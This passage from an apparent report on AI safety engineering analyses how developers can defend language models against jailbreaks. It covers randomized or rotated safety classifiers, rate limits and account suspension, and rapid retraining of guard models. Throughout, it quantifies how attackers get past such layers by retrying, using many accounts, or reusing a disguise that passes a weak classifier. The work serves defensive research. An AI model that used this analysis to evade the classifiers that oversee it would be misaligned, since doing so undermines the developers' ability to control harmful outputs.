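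| Classifier | Riddles that pass | Stories that pass |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 40% |

If the developer always runs B, the attacker sends stories and succeeds 40% of the time. If the developer instead picks A at random for one third of requests and B for the rest, riddles pass ⅓ × 80% of the time and stories pass ⅔ × 40%, or about 27% in both cases. The attacker can't do better on a single try, even knowing the odds. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. It fits Kerckhoffs's principle, since the developer has to hide only the outcome of each draw.

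The argument assumes that the developer can't run both classifiers. If both checked every request and either could block it, no riddle or story in this example would get through.

It also considers only one try. Suppose an attempt passes one of three classifiers, and the system draws one at random each time. The first try succeeds with probability ⅓. If the attacker sends the same request five times, the probability of at least one success is

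1 − (⅔)⁵ ≈ 87%

On average, the attacker needs three tries, compared with one if the system always used the classifier that the request passes. Running all three classifiers on each request would block every try, but it would take three times the computation and probably block more harmless requests.

Randomization is more useful if the attacker can't keep getting new draws. The developer can limit attempts, suspend accounts, or draw once for each account and keep the result.

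| Arrangement | Chance that at least one of five planned tries succeeds |
|---|---|
| New draw for each try | 87% |
| New draw for each try, account suspended after two flags | 56% |
| One draw per account, all tries from the same account | 33% |
| One draw per account, tries from five accounts | 87% |
| All three classifiers check every try | 0% |

The fourth row shows why these measures depend on how hard accounts are to get. The draw should also depend on something the attacker can't easily change. If the system chose a classifier based on the request's text, an attacker could get a new draw by changing a word. But if the draw is fixed, an attacker who gets the vulnerable classifier can keep using the same disguise until the developer notices.

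Randomly choosing from many combinations of detectors doesn't necessarily make a stack harder to defeat. If a system picks 5 of 20 detectors for each request, there are 15,504 possible combinations. But a request that can pass 18 of the 20 gets through 55% of the time, because the system leaves out the other two that often. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that an attacker can often find an input that works across a moderate number of random choices and will also work on new ones.

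Randomization has helped in some experiments. Fan Yang, in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (2018), found that adding randomness during both training and use made a spam filter and an intrusion detector more robust. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) proposes randomizing the responses to an attacker's probes to mislead the attacker about the detector. An attacker can counter this by repeating each probe. If 20% of responses are wrong at random, the majority of five is right 94% of the time, so the attacker needs about five times as many probes. In a chatbot, a random error that allows a harmful request can also give the attacker the answer.

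*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness is often unnecessary and can make a defense more vulnerable to repeated attempts, and recommends avoiding it where possible. Randomness also makes testing harder, because a single attempt may be blocked only by chance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises testers to fix the random choice first and confirm that their attacks work, then restore the randomness and see whether the success rate falls. Testers of a stack could try each possible classifier separately, which also makes it easier to find one that is much weaker than the others.

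Repeated attempts can help an attacker even if the developer never adds randomness, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Perturbation voting, from the seven-layer experiment, adds another source of randomness. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) proposes monitoring incoming queries for patterns that indicate evasion, which could expose an attacker who keeps sending similar requests.

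### Updating the safeguards

An update can block an attack that already works. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested this by retraining a guard model on a few examples of new jailbreaks, along with many variants generated from them. The variants helped the guard generalize from so few examples. The retraining greatly reduced the success of jailbreaks both similar and less similar to the examples, and only modestly increased refusals of harmless requests.

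The delay in stopping an attack includes the time taken to notice it as well as the time taken to retrain the guard. If a developer takes 20 days to notice an attack and 5 to retrain and test the guard, the attack works for 25 days. Retraining and testing in one day would shorten this to 21 days, while noticing the attack in half the time would shorten it to 15. *Rapid Response* lists real-time detection of jailbreaks as a subject for further research.

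The attacker also needs time to find a replacement. If each attack works for *w* days and finding the next takes *f* days, the attacker has a working attack for a fraction *w*/(*w* + *f*) of the time, assuming the search starts only when the old attack stops working.

| Days each attack works | Days to find the next one | Share of time with a working attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 71% |
| 15 | 10 | 60% |
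| 25 | 40 | 38% |
| 15 | 40 | 27% |

In this example, an update that also blocks related attacks helps more than noticing attacks ten days sooner, because it makes the next attack harder to find. An attacker who has already saved several unrelated attacks loses almost no time when the developer blocks one of them.

Fast updates can also cause new mistakes, as they did with Fable 5's added cyber classifier and OpenAI's Codex reviewer. Small increases in false refusals add up. If each of 20 updates wrongly blocked a different 0.1% of harmless requests, the false refusal rate would rise by 2 percentage points. The developer should also retest old attacks, since a retrained classifier may miss something it used to catch.

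Retraining every layer on the same new attack may make the layers more alike. If any layer can block a request on its own, retraining one may be enough to stop that attack. The developer could then use the attack to test whether the other layers generalize, though the stack would depend on the retrained layer to stop it until they did.

A developer could also rotate classifiers, for example by switching among three of them each week. This works like a slow random draw, because an attacker with a disguised request that passes one of the three can retry it each week, and it may work within two weeks of first failing. Rotation interrupts a search that builds on earlier results, such as one that needs two weeks of gradual improvement against the same classifier. It doesn't lengthen a search by blind guessing if each guess has the same chance against all three classifiers.

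Rotation also makes outside testing harder, because a report on one week's classifier may not apply to the next. The developer has to measure how each of the three classifiers works with the rest of the stack, and the protection each week depends on which one is running. If computing costs allow, running all three at once would stop more attacks than rotating them.
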